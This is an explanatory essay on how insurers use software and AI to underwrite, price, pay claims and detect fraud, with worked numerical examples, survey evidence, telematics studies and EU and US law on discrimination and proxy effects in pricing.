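# Automated decision-making in insurance and the transparency owed to policyholders

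## How insurers price, select and pay, and where software decides

Insurance is a contract under which a company promises to pay for specified losses, such as a burst pipe or a hospital stay, in return for a payment called the premium. The company must decide whom to cover, what to charge each customer and which claims to pay. For most of the industry's history, underwriters, actuaries (who estimate risks) and claims staff made these decisions using manuals and printed rate tables. Software now assists with all of these decisions and makes some of them without human involvement.

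An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces without a human able and willing to change it. A quote that appears on a website seconds after the customer fills in a form is usually one. Whether a denied claim is one depends on what the employee who signed the letter could have done about it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a narrower legal test, the Article 22 test. The customer sees mainly the result, whether or not the decision was automated. Legislators and courts have given quite different answers on how much the insurer should have to tell the customer about the data and method behind it, and those answers are hard to judge without knowing how the business works.

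### Pooling, the premium and the duty of disclosure

Suppose that 10,000 households each face a 1% chance of losing €13,000 in a given year. A single household will lose either nothing or €13,000, so it cannot budget for the average, but an insurer that covers all 10,000 can. The insurer's expected claims are €130 per household (1% of €13,000). If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average cost is only about €13, so claims will cost between €104 and €156 per household in roughly 19 years out of 20. Combining risks in this way is called pooling, and it depends heavily on independence. A flood damages a whole street at once, so adding more houses from the same street to the pool does not help.

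The premium has to cover expected claims, the insurer's costs and a margin for profit and bad years. With costs of €50 and a margin of €20, each household in the example pays €200.

Real households, however, differ in risk. Suppose half of the 10,000 have expected claims of €80 and the other half €180. A uniform premium of €200 still covers the insurer's total costs, but it overcharges the low-risk half, whom the insurer could serve for €150. If these households can judge their own risk, or if a competitor can judge it and offers them €150, some of them leave. Once they have all left, each remaining household costs the insurer €250 but pays only €200. The insurer raises the premium, and the lowest-risk households still in the pool start to look for other insurers. Economists call this adverse selection. It is the standard argument for risk-based pricing, which means charging each customer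 in line with the insurer's estimate of their expected claims.

The strength of this pressure depends on the market. Many customers do not shop around. One insurer in the *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), published by the EU's supervisory body for the sector, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), said that only around 20% of its customer base changes from one year to the next. Where the law makes cover compulsory, as it commonly does for motor liability, low-risk customers can change insurer but cannot easily leave the market.

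Only the customer knows some of the facts that determine the risk, such as whether the roof leaks or the flat stands empty all winter. Insurance law therefore places a duty of disclosure on the customer. Traditionally, applicants had to disclose every fact that would influence a prudent insurer, even if nobody had asked about it. Some countries have softened this duty for consumers. Under a British statute of 2012, a consumer need only take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts, which in practice means answering the insurer's questions carefully and honestly. An insurer that discovers a deliberately false answer can still treat the policy as void and refuse the claim, and for a careless answer it can often reduce the payment. Customers therefore have to answer accurately without knowing which answers affect the price, while an insurer with access to outside databases can check those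 answers against records the customer may never have seen.

### One customer, four decisions

When a customer applies online for household insurance on a flat, the insurer starts with underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms. The form supplies the address, the type and age of the building and the customer's recent claims. The insurer may add data that it looks up itself, such as flood maps. Insurers told EIOPA they wanted better access to datasets including real estate registries, weather records, claims histories and the locations of fire stations. The software then accepts the application, declines it, refers it to an underwriter or attaches conditions, such as an exclusion or a higher excess (the part of each loss that the customer bears). An underwriter can ask for a survey of the building and accept a risk that the software would not, but an application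 that the software declines outright may never reach a person.

The insurer accepts this customer, and the software calculates a price. The tariff starts from a base of €200 for a reference household and multiplies it by a number for each rating factor, a characteristic that raises or lowers the premium. This customer's premium rises because the flat is in an expensive zone, the customer's age band has above-average claims, and there was a claim two years ago.

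| Step | Multiplier | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | €200 |
| Zone | 1.5 | €300 |
| Age | 1.2 | €360 |
| Recent claim | 1.25 | €450 |

The figures are invented, and a real tariff has more factors and often adds fixed costs separately. The order of multiplication does not affect the total, but it changes the euro amount attributed to each factor. The recent claim adds €90 when it comes last and would add only €50 if it came first.

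People influence the price mostly before a customer requests a quote. Actuaries estimate the multipliers, managers approve the tariff, and software applies it to thousands of quotes that nobody examines individually. An agent or broker who makes the sale may have some discretion over discounts. Sales through agents and brokers are still more common in Europe than sales through digital channels, which accounted on average for 19% of non-life premiums and 9% of life premiums among EIOPA's respondents.

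The renewal price may also differ from €450. In EIOPA's survey, 51 insurers reported AI that estimates how likely individual customers are to cancel or shop around. An insurer can use such an estimate to choose whom to telephone or to help set the price. The second use is called price optimisation, which means setting a price partly by how likely the customer is to accept it or stay, rather than by expected claims alone. EIOPA's count does not separate the two uses.

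Some months later a pipe bursts and ruins the kitchen floor. The data are now messier and include a description in the customer's own words, some photographs, a plumber's invoice and the policy wording. Software can check that the policy was in force, compare the cause of the damage with the exclusions and estimate the cost of repair. It may then pay the claim, deny it or send it to a claims handler. EIOPA found relatively high levels of automation in approving and denying claims. In most other uses, the system suggested an answer and a person made the final decision.

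American health insurers often make a comparable decision before treatment. Under prior authorisation, they pay for certain treatments only if they have approved them in advance. For individual policies, 52 companies reported AI for approving requests and 9 for denying them, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators. These counts probably include plans and trials, because the same memo puts the share in production for prior authorisation at 29%, the lowest of ten areas of operation. The imbalance between approvals and denials is somewhat reassuring, though an insurer that automates only approvals still lets software determine which patients wait for a reviewer.

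Before the insurer pays for the kitchen floor, it may run a fraud check. The check uses the claim itself, the customer's history, the repairer's billing pattern and any links to other claimants. It typically produces a score or a flag, and a high score sends the file to an investigator, who can clear it. The customer may notice only a delay. Fraud software can also speed up claims. In the NAIC survey, 38 companies reported tools for individual policies that detect suspect claims and refer them onward, and 29 reported automatic decisions on claims that raised no suspicion.

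### Rules, tables, trees and text

Several kinds of software can be used to make these decisions. The simplest is a rule engine, which applies conditions written by people, such as referring any claim above €5,000 or declining any flat that stands empty for more than 60 days. It makes no estimates, and its rules stay the same until someone edits them. It can refuse a customer without human involvement, so a decision can be fully automated without AI in the usual sense.

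The €450 premium has the form of a generalised linear model (GLM), long the standard tool of insurance pricing. The actuary chooses the characteristics, and a fitting procedure finds the coefficients that best match past claims. Pricing models usually work on a logarithmic scale, where effects add up:

ln(premium) = ln(200) + ln(1.5) + ln(1.2) + ln(1.25)

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product, 200 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 450. Actuaries often fit one model for how frequently customers claim and another for the average size of a claim, and multiply the results. A multiplicative tariff is transparent because anyone who has it can look up the multiplier for a recent claim, which is 1.25 for every customer. If the actuary believes that a claim means something different in one zone than in another, they have to add this interaction to the model deliberately, and it then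 appears as an extra entry in the table.

Gradient-boosted trees use the same kind of historical data but do not produce such a table. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for everybody, such as the average claim cost. It then builds a small decision tree that sorts customers by a sequence of yes-or-no questions (is the flat in this zone? was there a claim in the past three years?), chosen to reduce the remaining errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to each customer's prediction and repeats the procedure, often hundreds of times. With 500 trees of eight end points each, the model contains up to 4,000 numbers, and each customer's price depends on 500 of them, one from each tree.

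Each tree checks factors in sequence, so the effect of one factor depends on the others. A recent claim might raise the price by 10% for one household and by 60% for another in a different zone and age band. The insurer can recompute any individual price exactly, and a patient reader could follow any single tree, but the model contains no single multiplier for a recent claim. Specialists have developed methods for approximating what each factor contributed, but these raise problems about what counts as an explanation.

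When EIOPA surveyed insurers, they mostly used techniques it called "more simple and explainable", including tree-based algorithms and advanced regressions. That description suits a single tree, but for a model that combines 500 trees it seems to make sense only by comparison with neural networks, which insurers expected to move towards as they gained experience. Several insurers also ran AI systems as "challenger" models in pricing and underwriting. A boosted model in that role may never set a customer's price, but it can help the actuary find an interaction worth adding to the GLM.

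Language models take in free text and produce text or extract particular facts from a document. In its survey of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), EIOPA (2026) found that 64% of reported uses were back-office tools, including data extraction from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports. This work is mostly clerical, but an extracted fact can decide a claim. If a language model misreads the date on the plumber's invoice and places the leak before the start of the policy, a rule engine that works correctly will deny the claim. Insurers in the survey named hallucinations, meaning inaccurate or invented outputs, as the leading risk of these systems.

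### How widely insurers use AI

Industry surveys report how many insurers use AI, not how many decisions are automated, and they define AI in quite different ways.

In EIOPA's digitalisation survey, 209 insurers in 22 EU countries described their position in 2022. Half of them used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance. By area, 85 insurers reported using it in customer service, 82 in fraud detection, 78 in claims management, 71 in pricing and 62 in underwriting, although EIOPA cautioned that some may have included uses they only expected. Only 27 used it across the whole value chain. The questionnaire defined AI as systems with some autonomy that rely on machine learning or on "logic- and knowledge based approaches", so an insurer could have counted an elaborate rule engine. The share of respondents using AI also varied by question, and was 61% on a different item in the same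 survey.

The American figure commentators are most likely to quote is higher. NAIC (2025) reported that 84% of health insurers were using AI or machine learning in some capacity. Sixteen states ran the survey between November 2024 and January 2025. The 93 companies that responded each had either more than $250 million in annual premiums or a significant share of a relevant market, so the result describes large insurers. The survey's definition also expressly included GLMs, so a company whose only "AI" was a regression model of a kind long familiar to actuaries would have counted as a user.

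The same difficulty affects comparisons between types of insurance. Humphreys reported that 92% of health insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it, compared with 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers in earlier surveys. The health and life surveys included GLMs, but the car and home surveys did not. The gap between car and life insurers must be wider than the percentages suggest, and it is unclear from these figures whether health insurers are ahead of car insurers.

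In the NAIC survey, 37% of companies had AI in production for pricing and plan design, but none had put into production an AI model that calculates the rating factors used to set premiums. The systems in use presumably do other work, such as designing plans for particular groups. Health insurers also have little to calculate in the US individual and small-group markets, where the law lets premiums vary only by age, location, tobacco use and family size.

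The newest European figures come from EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which covered 347 insurers in 25 countries. These insurers represent an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a digest by the consultancy iason. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 65% of them already use generative AI and a further 23% plan to adopt it within three years. The 65% does not show growth from the earlier 50%, because the survey deliberately covered only generative AI, as EIOPA (2025) explained at its launch. It therefore excludes GLMs, boosted trees and conventional fraud scores.

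Most of these insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Andres Lehtmets, who writes a newsletter on the sector, puts the proportion at 75% for customer-facing applications. Insurers described 957 uses, of which DLA Piper counts 84 as agentic, meaning the system carries out a task with some independence. Mitton and Smith (2026) concluded in *Generative AI EU Market Survey* that using such agents outside closely controlled situations would be "a very bold choice" compared with the rest of the market. The survey opened in May 2025, so these figures are the most likely to be out of date.

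AI adoption is higher still in Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put it at 75% of financial firms, and Tech Monitor reported 95% for the insurers among them. The 2026 edition found 86% across the financial sector, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026).

Insurers reported all of these figures themselves, and the answers may depend on who responded. Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026) describes a BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives in which top executives and the managers one level below them differed by 22 percentage points on how far the technology had advanced.

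## What automation offers policyholders and insurers

Supporters of automation in insurance claim six main benefits: faster decisions, more consistent decisions, more accurate prices, safer behaviour, less fraud, and cover for people whom insurers used to refuse. The evidence is strongest on driving, where researchers have run randomised trials and followed hundreds of thousands of motorists. Most figures on speed, fraud and access come from insurers or companies that sell services to them.

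### Faster decisions

An application for life insurance traditionally involves a blood or urine test and a physical examination, which can take weeks. Under accelerated underwriting, the insurer waives these for applicants whose answers and electronic records, such as prescriptions, suggest they are healthy. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covered 30 US life insurers, put the mean time from application to decision at 9 working days for accelerated cases and 28 for traditional ones. Only about 12% of applications qualified for a fully automated decision, and another 47% qualified for an accelerated process in which an underwriter still reviews the file. The 19-day difference probably overstates the time saved, because insurers reserve the fast route for certain ages and amounts of cover, and many of those applicants would have been simple cases anyway.

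The skipped medical tests would sometimes have revealed additional risks. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, analysed random audits of more than 33,000 applicants in 30 US programmes. In some audits the applicant took the full tests before the decision, and in others an underwriter read the medical records afterwards. For 81% of applicants, the audit confirmed the risk class assigned by the fast process. From the differences among the rest, Seeman and Herzog estimated that expected death claims were 12% to 15% higher than under full underwriting, an excess the industry calls mortality slippage. They relied on audits because the customers are mostly young and few have died. Of the confirmed tobacco users in the audits, 40% had not disclosed their tobacco use.

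Insurers accept this cost knowingly. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, compare it to a sales promotion, which pays for itself if an easier application brings in enough extra business. In their example, the insurer loses $69 in today's money when the fast process assigns too favourable a class to a 35-year-old man seeking $250,000 of cover for 20 years. An insurer that builds such losses into its prices charges non-smokers slightly more to cover smokers who did not disclose their smoking. Better records can reduce these losses. Hu, Pickett and Waas (2025), in *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence*, found that electronic health records reduced slippage more than any other single digital source they studied.

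Faster decisions can also delay the discovery of false answers. In Gen Re's survey, 41% of insurers requested doctors' statements on some customers after issuing the policy. A false answer that a blood test would have exposed at the start may then surface months later, when the insurer can cancel the policy and the customer may have given up other cover.

In American health insurance, the argument for speed centres on prior authorisation. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide many older Americans with public health cover, approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues argue in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) that software could approve the clear cases at once and leave medical reviewers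 more time for the rest. They add that evidence on how well these tools work is scarce, and Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers had not shared data that would show a benefit to their clients. The high approval rate also supports a simpler reform, ending the requirement for treatments that insurers almost always approve. Automation could instead lead insurers to require authorisation more often by making reviews cheaper, and Mello and her colleagues worry that it will also make wrongful denials cheaper to issue.

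### More consistent decisions

Two underwriters may read the same medical file differently. A pricing model or rule engine gives the same output for the same inputs, although a language model may extract different facts from the same document on different runs. A fixed model is also easier to audit than an underwriter. An insurer can run 10,000 past applications through it, change one fact in each, run them again, and count how many decisions change.

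Insurers do not seem to prioritize consistency. Only 17% of Gen Re's respondents ranked it among their top three underwriting goals, compared with 52% for a shorter time to issue. The audits of accelerated underwriting also do not show whether software is more consistent than people. The 81% agreement rate measures how often a fast process and a thorough one reach the same decision, and Seeman and Herzog give no figure for how often two underwriters agree on the same full file.

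Insurers also revise their systems often. In Gen Re's survey, 65% had made material changes to their underwriting programmes in the previous 12 months, so identical applicants could get different answers if they applied months apart. Consistency also spreads errors, because a faulty rule gives the same wrong answer to everyone it applies to, while a careless underwriter harms only the customers they handle.

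### More accurate prices

More data and more flexible models can separate customers a coarse tariff treats alike. Staff at the life insurer MassMutual used past applications to build a score that predicts mortality. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, 2019) reported that the score outperformed traditional underwriting by 6% on claims, and a later paper, *Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI*, reported 9% fewer claims in the healthiest group of applicants. Both results come from the company's own evaluations. They may be consistent with the audits of accelerated underwriting, because a model that ranks applicants better than a person with the same evidence can still rank them worse when the process collects less evidence.

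*Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (2020) found that machine learning predicted the costs of employers' health plans better than actuarial models did. The gains were largest for groups with up to 500 people or less than eight months of claims history. The researchers tested the model on groups left out of its training data, but not on later years, although claims patterns change over time. They also lacked the ethnicity data needed to check for racial bias. A factor that predicts costs accurately can still produce proxy discrimination by standing in for membership of a protected group.

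The most detailed independent evidence comes from car insurance. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large US insurer that invited new customers to plug a monitoring device into their cars for up to six months. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. After monitoring ended, the best-scoring fifth of the drivers who completed it had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. Monitoring had revealed differences in risk that did not show up in age, postcode and accident records.

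Such accuracy can benefit some customers at the expense of others. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 people, of whom 900 have expected claims of €300 each and 100 have expected claims of €1,300 each. Total claims are €400,000, so a common premium of €400 covers them, leaving aside expenses and profit. If the insurer learns who belongs to which group and prices accordingly, each low-risk customer saves €100 and each high-risk customer pays €900 more. The savings and the increases both come to €90,000, and total claims do not change.

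Real models misclassify some people. Suppose the insurer's model flags 80 of the 100 high-risk customers and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 low-risk ones. The 170 flagged customers cost about €771 each on average, and the other 830 cost about €324 each.

| Pricing | 900 low-risk customers | 100 high-risk customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common premium | All pay €400 | All pay €400 | €400,000 |
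| Exact pricing | All pay €300 | All pay €1,300 | €400,000 |
| Imperfect model | 810 pay €324, 90 pay €771 | 20 pay €324, 80 pay €771 | €400,000 |

The imperfect model is more accurate than the common premium by the usual statistical measure, reducing the average squared error by about 31%. However, 90 low-risk people now each pay almost twice the common premium and €471 more than their expected claims. The model's average accuracy does not reveal these customers, who have the most to gain from learning why their price is high.

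Customers as a group gain only if something else changes, for example if they prevent some losses. If the 100 high-risk customers cut their expected claims by a fifth this way, total claims would fall by €26,000, or €26 for each person in the pool.

Automated pricing can also reduce adverse selection. Suppose an insurer has 900 low-risk customers with expected claims of €300 each and 100 high-risk customers with expected claims of €1,300 each, so a common premium would be €400. If each low-risk customer values cover at €350, they all go without, and the remaining 100 have to pay €1,300. Exact pricing brings the 900 back at €300, leaving each of them €50 better off, while the high-risk customers still pay €1,300. There is some evidence of a similar effect in sales channels. *The Risk Screening Effect of Digital Insurance Distribution* (2024) found that customers who bought certain life and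 health policies digitally were lower-risk than those who bought offline, mainly because the digital channels attracted new low-risk buyers.

Automation could also lower expenses. If it cut administrative costs from €50 to €30 per policy, a pool of 1,000 policies could save €20,000. Insurers pass on such savings only if competition forces them to, however. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the average driver gave up $284 a year by not switching to a better offer, which suggests that competitive pressure is rather weak.

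### Safer driving

The best-documented method of prevention is telematics, or usage-based car insurance. A device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records behaviour such as speeding and hard braking, and the insurer adjusts the price accordingly. About one US driver in four opts in, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026).

Jin and Vasserman compared claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored customers to account for other changes over the same time. With about 755,000 drivers in each period, monitored drivers had 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car than afterwards. They used the device for 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimated that monitoring for a full six months would reduce claims by about 30%. These drivers were volunteers, and people who declined may be less able or willing to change how they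 drive.

The insurer told customers which behaviours affected the discount (high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking) but not how much each one counted. The device could also beep when it recorded a driving fault. Drivers could apparently improve without knowing the formula, as long as they knew what to avoid and got prompt feedback.

Claims rose again after monitoring ended, but a randomised trial found more lasting improvement. In *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,449 drivers to a control group or to one of three versions of weekly feedback with a reward of up to $100. Over 12 weeks, the feedback groups reduced speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%, relative to the control group. These reductions persisted for six more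 weeks without feedback or rewards. Handheld phone use did not improve.

The two studies measured different things. The trial's app was still recording during the last six weeks, whereas the drivers in the earlier study were no longer monitored. The trial's control group also carried the app, so the trial isolates the effect of feedback and money, while Jin and Vasserman's estimate includes the effect of knowing one is being watched. The trial counted risky manoeuvres, not crashes. Penn Medicine quoted Ebert as saying that universal enrolment could prevent 300,000 US crashes a year, but that figure is an extrapolation. The *FEEDBACK trial*, which has a published protocol, will measure crashes directly.

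The design of the reward seems to matter. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, ran a randomised trial with 2,020 customers of the US insurer Progressive, whose median handheld phone use was 216 seconds per hour of driving. Groups that received both money and weekly comparisons with similar drivers reduced their phone use by 15% to 21% relative to the control group. Neither money nor feedback alone had a detectable effect. The money-only group received a single payment at the end, similar to an ordinary telematics discount. Both trials had industry involvement. Employees of Progressive and its technology supplier co-wrote the paper on this trial, and insurers affiliated with the motoring organisation AAA help to fund the foundation that paid for the other.

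Jin and Vasserman also estimated how much of the benefit came from better driving and how much from better pricing. In their model, the monitoring programme produced a net gain for customers and insurers of $13.30 per driver per year, or 1.7% of the premium. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its competitors lost $6.20. Without the improvement in driving, the net gain would have been $4.80. Safer driving therefore accounted for 64% of the benefit, which is broadly consistent with the example of the 1,000 customers.

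Many drivers dislike being monitored. Only about 15% of eligible customers in Jin and Vasserman's data agreed to it, and the average driver would have needed a gain of about $93 to do so. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) recounts how General Motors sold driving data to two data brokers without its customers' consent. The brokers turned the data into risk scores for car insurers, and many customers then paid more or could not get cover. Secret monitoring can redistribute premiums, but it cannot prevent crashes, because drivers who do not know they are being recorded have no reason to drive differently.

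### Less fraud

Honest customers pay for fraud through their premiums. Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, estimated in 2020 that detected and undetected fraud cost European insurers and their customers €13 billion a year. It argued that AI could reduce this cost by spotting patterns across many sources that a person might miss. The estimate is the industry's own and includes a guess at undetected fraud. It also covers the total cost of fraud, whereas the saving from AI would be the value of the extra fraud it stops, minus the cost of running it and investigating the people it flags.

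Fraud-detection software can flag many honest customers, because most claimants are honest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged claims are honest. If an investigator clears those customers within a day, lower premiums may justify the inconvenience. If the flag delays payment for weeks, or is passed to another insurer, a small group of honest people bears most of the burden of protecting everyone else.

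Automation can also make deception easier. The smokers who kept quiet in accelerated underwriting would have faced a laboratory test under the older process.

### Cover for people once refused

An insurer that knows only an applicant's diagnosis may refuse everyone who has it. Milliman's *Expanding life insurance coverage with confidence* gives the example of a person with diabetes whose insurance records show regular eye and foot checks and no sign of heart disease. A model that reads those records could identify this person as a good candidate for life insurance within minutes. Milliman sells such models, and its example illustrates how they might widen access without measuring how many people have obtained cover. CGAP's *Role of Data in Inclusive Insurance* describes how insurers also reach previously excluded people by working with local organisations and online platforms and using their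 data.

More detailed data can help some people in a refused group and leave others worse off. Suppose an insurer refuses all 100 high-risk people in the earlier example, and new records then show that 60 of them have expected claims of €500 each and the other 40 have €2,500 each. The average is still €1,300, but the insurer can now cover the 60 at €500. If a competitor had been willing to cover the whole group at €1,300, the other 40 are now worse off, because that competitor will lose its lower-risk customers and have to charge €2,500.

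Prevention might make those 40 people cheaper to insure, but competition can discourage insurers from offering it. Chan argues in *Risk Design* that the best prevention package may attract the people most likely to need it. An insurer with an excellent diabetes programme, for instance, could end up with more diabetic customers than its competitors. Chan concludes that insurers may have to weaken prevention, stop separating customers by risk, or subsidise high-risk enrolment.

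### Accuracy against solidarity

Whether accurate prices are fair is largely a dispute about who should bear the €90,000 that exact pricing shifts onto the high-risk group.

Supporters of fine risk differentiation argue that a fair premium matches the customer's risk. Insurance Europe defines differentiation as "treating comparable situations in the same way and different situations differently" and considers it central to how insurance works. On this view, the common premium is unfair because it makes 900 people pay €100 each towards losses expected among others. Some of the 900 may be poorer than the people they subsidise. Customers can also learn about danger from a price that reflects risk, and they pay less if they reduce that danger. In a voluntary market, adverse selection may end the subsidy anyway.

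Those who favour solidarity see the purpose of insurance as sharing misfortune. Being high-risk is often itself a misfortune, as nobody chooses an inherited disease. Someone who does not yet know which risk group they will belong to has a 90% chance of a €300 premium and a 10% chance of a €1,300 one. The average is €400, so anyone who dislikes uncertainty would rather pay €400 for certain. Exact pricing removes that protection, and an annual policy does not replace it, because a customer who falls ill this year may face a higher price at renewal.

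Economists call this danger reclassification risk. Jin and Vasserman found that it had little effect on whether drivers accepted monitoring. But the case for protecting policyholders from it is much stronger in health or life insurance, where one diagnosis can raise the price permanently.

This argument should depend heavily on whether customers can change the factor that raises their price, and whether low-risk customers can avoid subsidising high-risk ones. Charging more for speeding can prevent crashes, but charging more for an inherited disease only changes how much each customer pays. The subsidy is much harder to avoid where cover is compulsory and every insurer must follow the same pricing rules.

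An intermediate option is to cap the high-risk premium by law. With a cap of €700, low-risk customers would each have to pay about €367 for the insurer to collect its €400,000. The insurer would then lose €600 on every high-risk customer and would have good reason to turn them away. A cap therefore has to come with a duty to accept applicants, or with a fund that compensates insurers for taking on expensive ones.

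## When a price difference becomes unfair discrimination

Lawmakers can cap how much more a high-risk customer pays. They can also forbid insurers to charge more for a particular reason, such as the customer's sex, even if that reason predicts claims well. "Unfair discrimination" therefore has two meanings in insurance. American insurance law has traditionally applied the term to price differences that do not reflect differences in expected costs, whereas European equality law can prohibit a price difference even if it reflects those costs exactly.

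### Four reasons for a higher price

Suppose one customer pays €100 more than another for the same household cover. Under risk-based pricing, the insurer charges the extra €100 because it expects the first customer to claim that much more, perhaps due to older pipes.

Direct discrimination means that the price depends on a protected attribute itself, such as sex or ethnic origin. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, treat a pricing model as free of direct discrimination if it uses no protected attribute as a rating factor. It makes no difference whether the attribute predicts claims.

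Proxy discrimination means treating a protected group worse through a permitted characteristic that stands in for membership. Lindholm and his co-authors give native language as a clear example, because in some places it reveals a customer's ethnic group almost perfectly but has little effect on claims. Diabetes is a harder case because it raises the cost of health insurance by itself but is also more common in some ethnic groups. A model can therefore use it both to predict costs and as a proxy for ethnicity.

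With price optimisation, an insurer can charge different prices to customers who pose the same risk, without using a protected attribute. The customer who pays €100 more may simply be less likely to leave. To find out who will tolerate an increase, some insurers randomly vary the renewal prices of a subset of customers, record who cancels, and then choose the most profitable prices. Such price differences are unfair in the American sense but do not necessarily break European equality law.

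A single premium can contain all four elements, and the customer sees only the total.

### How sex became an unlawful rating factor

Until 2012, insurers in every EU country could charge men and women different premiums for life insurance. Women live longer on average, so they paid less for life cover and more for the same lifelong pension. Many countries also allowed insurers to price car insurance by sex.

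As a general rule, Article 5(1) of a 2004 EU directive on equal treatment prohibited sex-based differences in individuals' premiums or benefits in contracts concluded after 21 December 2007. Article 5(2) let countries keep proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate, published statistics supported them. Belgium used this exemption for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether the exemption was valid.

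In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a directive that made equal premiums for men and women the rule but allowed an exemption. The Council, which represents national governments, argued that men and women present different risks, so charging them different prices merely treats different situations differently. The Court accepted the underlying principle, which Insurance Europe uses in almost the same words to defend risk differentiation. But it held that the directive's purpose determines which situations are comparable, and that the legislature had already treated men and women as comparable by making equal premiums the rule. The exemption worked against that purpose because it had no end date, so the Court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

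The ruling therefore did not depend on whether the statistics were right. Sex predicted mortality as well after the ruling took effect on 21 December 2012 as it had before. It also did not establish that every accurate price difference between protected groups is unlawful. In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission explained that insurers could go on using age and disability, because EU law had not declared old and young customers comparable for this purpose. Critics can reasonably object that age is no more a matter of choice than sex, but the distinction rests on what the legislature had decided.

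The guidelines also let insurers keep using a customer's sex to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), aim advertising at men or women, and interpret medical information such as a family history of disease. The ban covered only new contracts. A policy that renewed automatically did not count as new, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical policies could continue to pay different premiums for years.

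The most important permission for automated pricing allows insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". An insurer may charge more for cars with powerful engines, for example, even if men drive more of them. EU law treats a neutral factor that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage as indirect discrimination, unless the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. An actuary who adds engine size to a table can manage this test, but it is much harder to apply to a model with 500 decision trees, where engine size may partly measure the car's danger and partly act as a proxy for the driver's sex.

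### Why deleting the attribute does not remove its effect

Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups of customers. Expected claims are €300 for each member of the first group and €500 for each member of the second. The law forbids the insurer to use group membership, so it deletes that column from its data and prices by area instead. The first group makes up 80% of customers in area 1 and 20% in area 2. Area itself has no effect on claims.

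| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the €300 group | 80% | 20% |
| Share in the €500 group | 20% | 80% |
| Price from a model blind to group | €340 | €460 |
| Discrimination-free price | €400 | €400 |

The blind model charges the average claims in each area, which are 0.8 × €300 + 0.2 × €500 = €340 in area 1 and 0.2 × €300 + 0.8 × €500 = €460 in area 2. It has no information about groups, yet on average it charges members of the first group €364 and members of the second €436. This restores €72 of the €200 difference that the law requires the insurer to ignore. A member of the first group who lives in area 2 pays €460, or €160 more than their own expected claims, because most people in that area belong to the second group.

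More data can make the problem worse. If the areas were smaller and each contained 99% of one group, the blind prices would be €302 and €498, almost what the insurer would charge if it used the forbidden attribute. A machine-learning model can achieve a similar separation by combining dozens of permitted factors, none of which identifies the group on its own. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the fitting procedure keeps whatever reduces the model's errors.

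The general formulas use Y for the claim, X for the permitted characteristics and D for the protected ones. The most accurate price uses everything and is the expected claim given both:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

The blind price uses only X. It equals an average of the accurate prices, weighted by how likely each group is among customers with those characteristics:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over the groups d

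The proxy effect enters through P(d | x), the 80% and 20% in the example. Lindholm and his co-authors replace it with weights that are the same for everyone, usually each group's share of all the insurer's customers:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d), summed over the groups d

Both groups make up half of the customers, so the price is 0.5 × €300 + 0.5 × €500 = €400 in each area.

In *What is fair?*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) define the same idea formally. They compare two portfolios that have the same mix of groups, the same mix of permitted characteristics and the same expected claims for each type of customer, and differ only in how the characteristics are distributed among the groups. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it charges a customer with given permitted characteristics the same price in both. The blind method fails this test because, if the two groups swapped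 areas, its price in area 1 would rise from €340 to €460 even though the area itself would be as safe as before.

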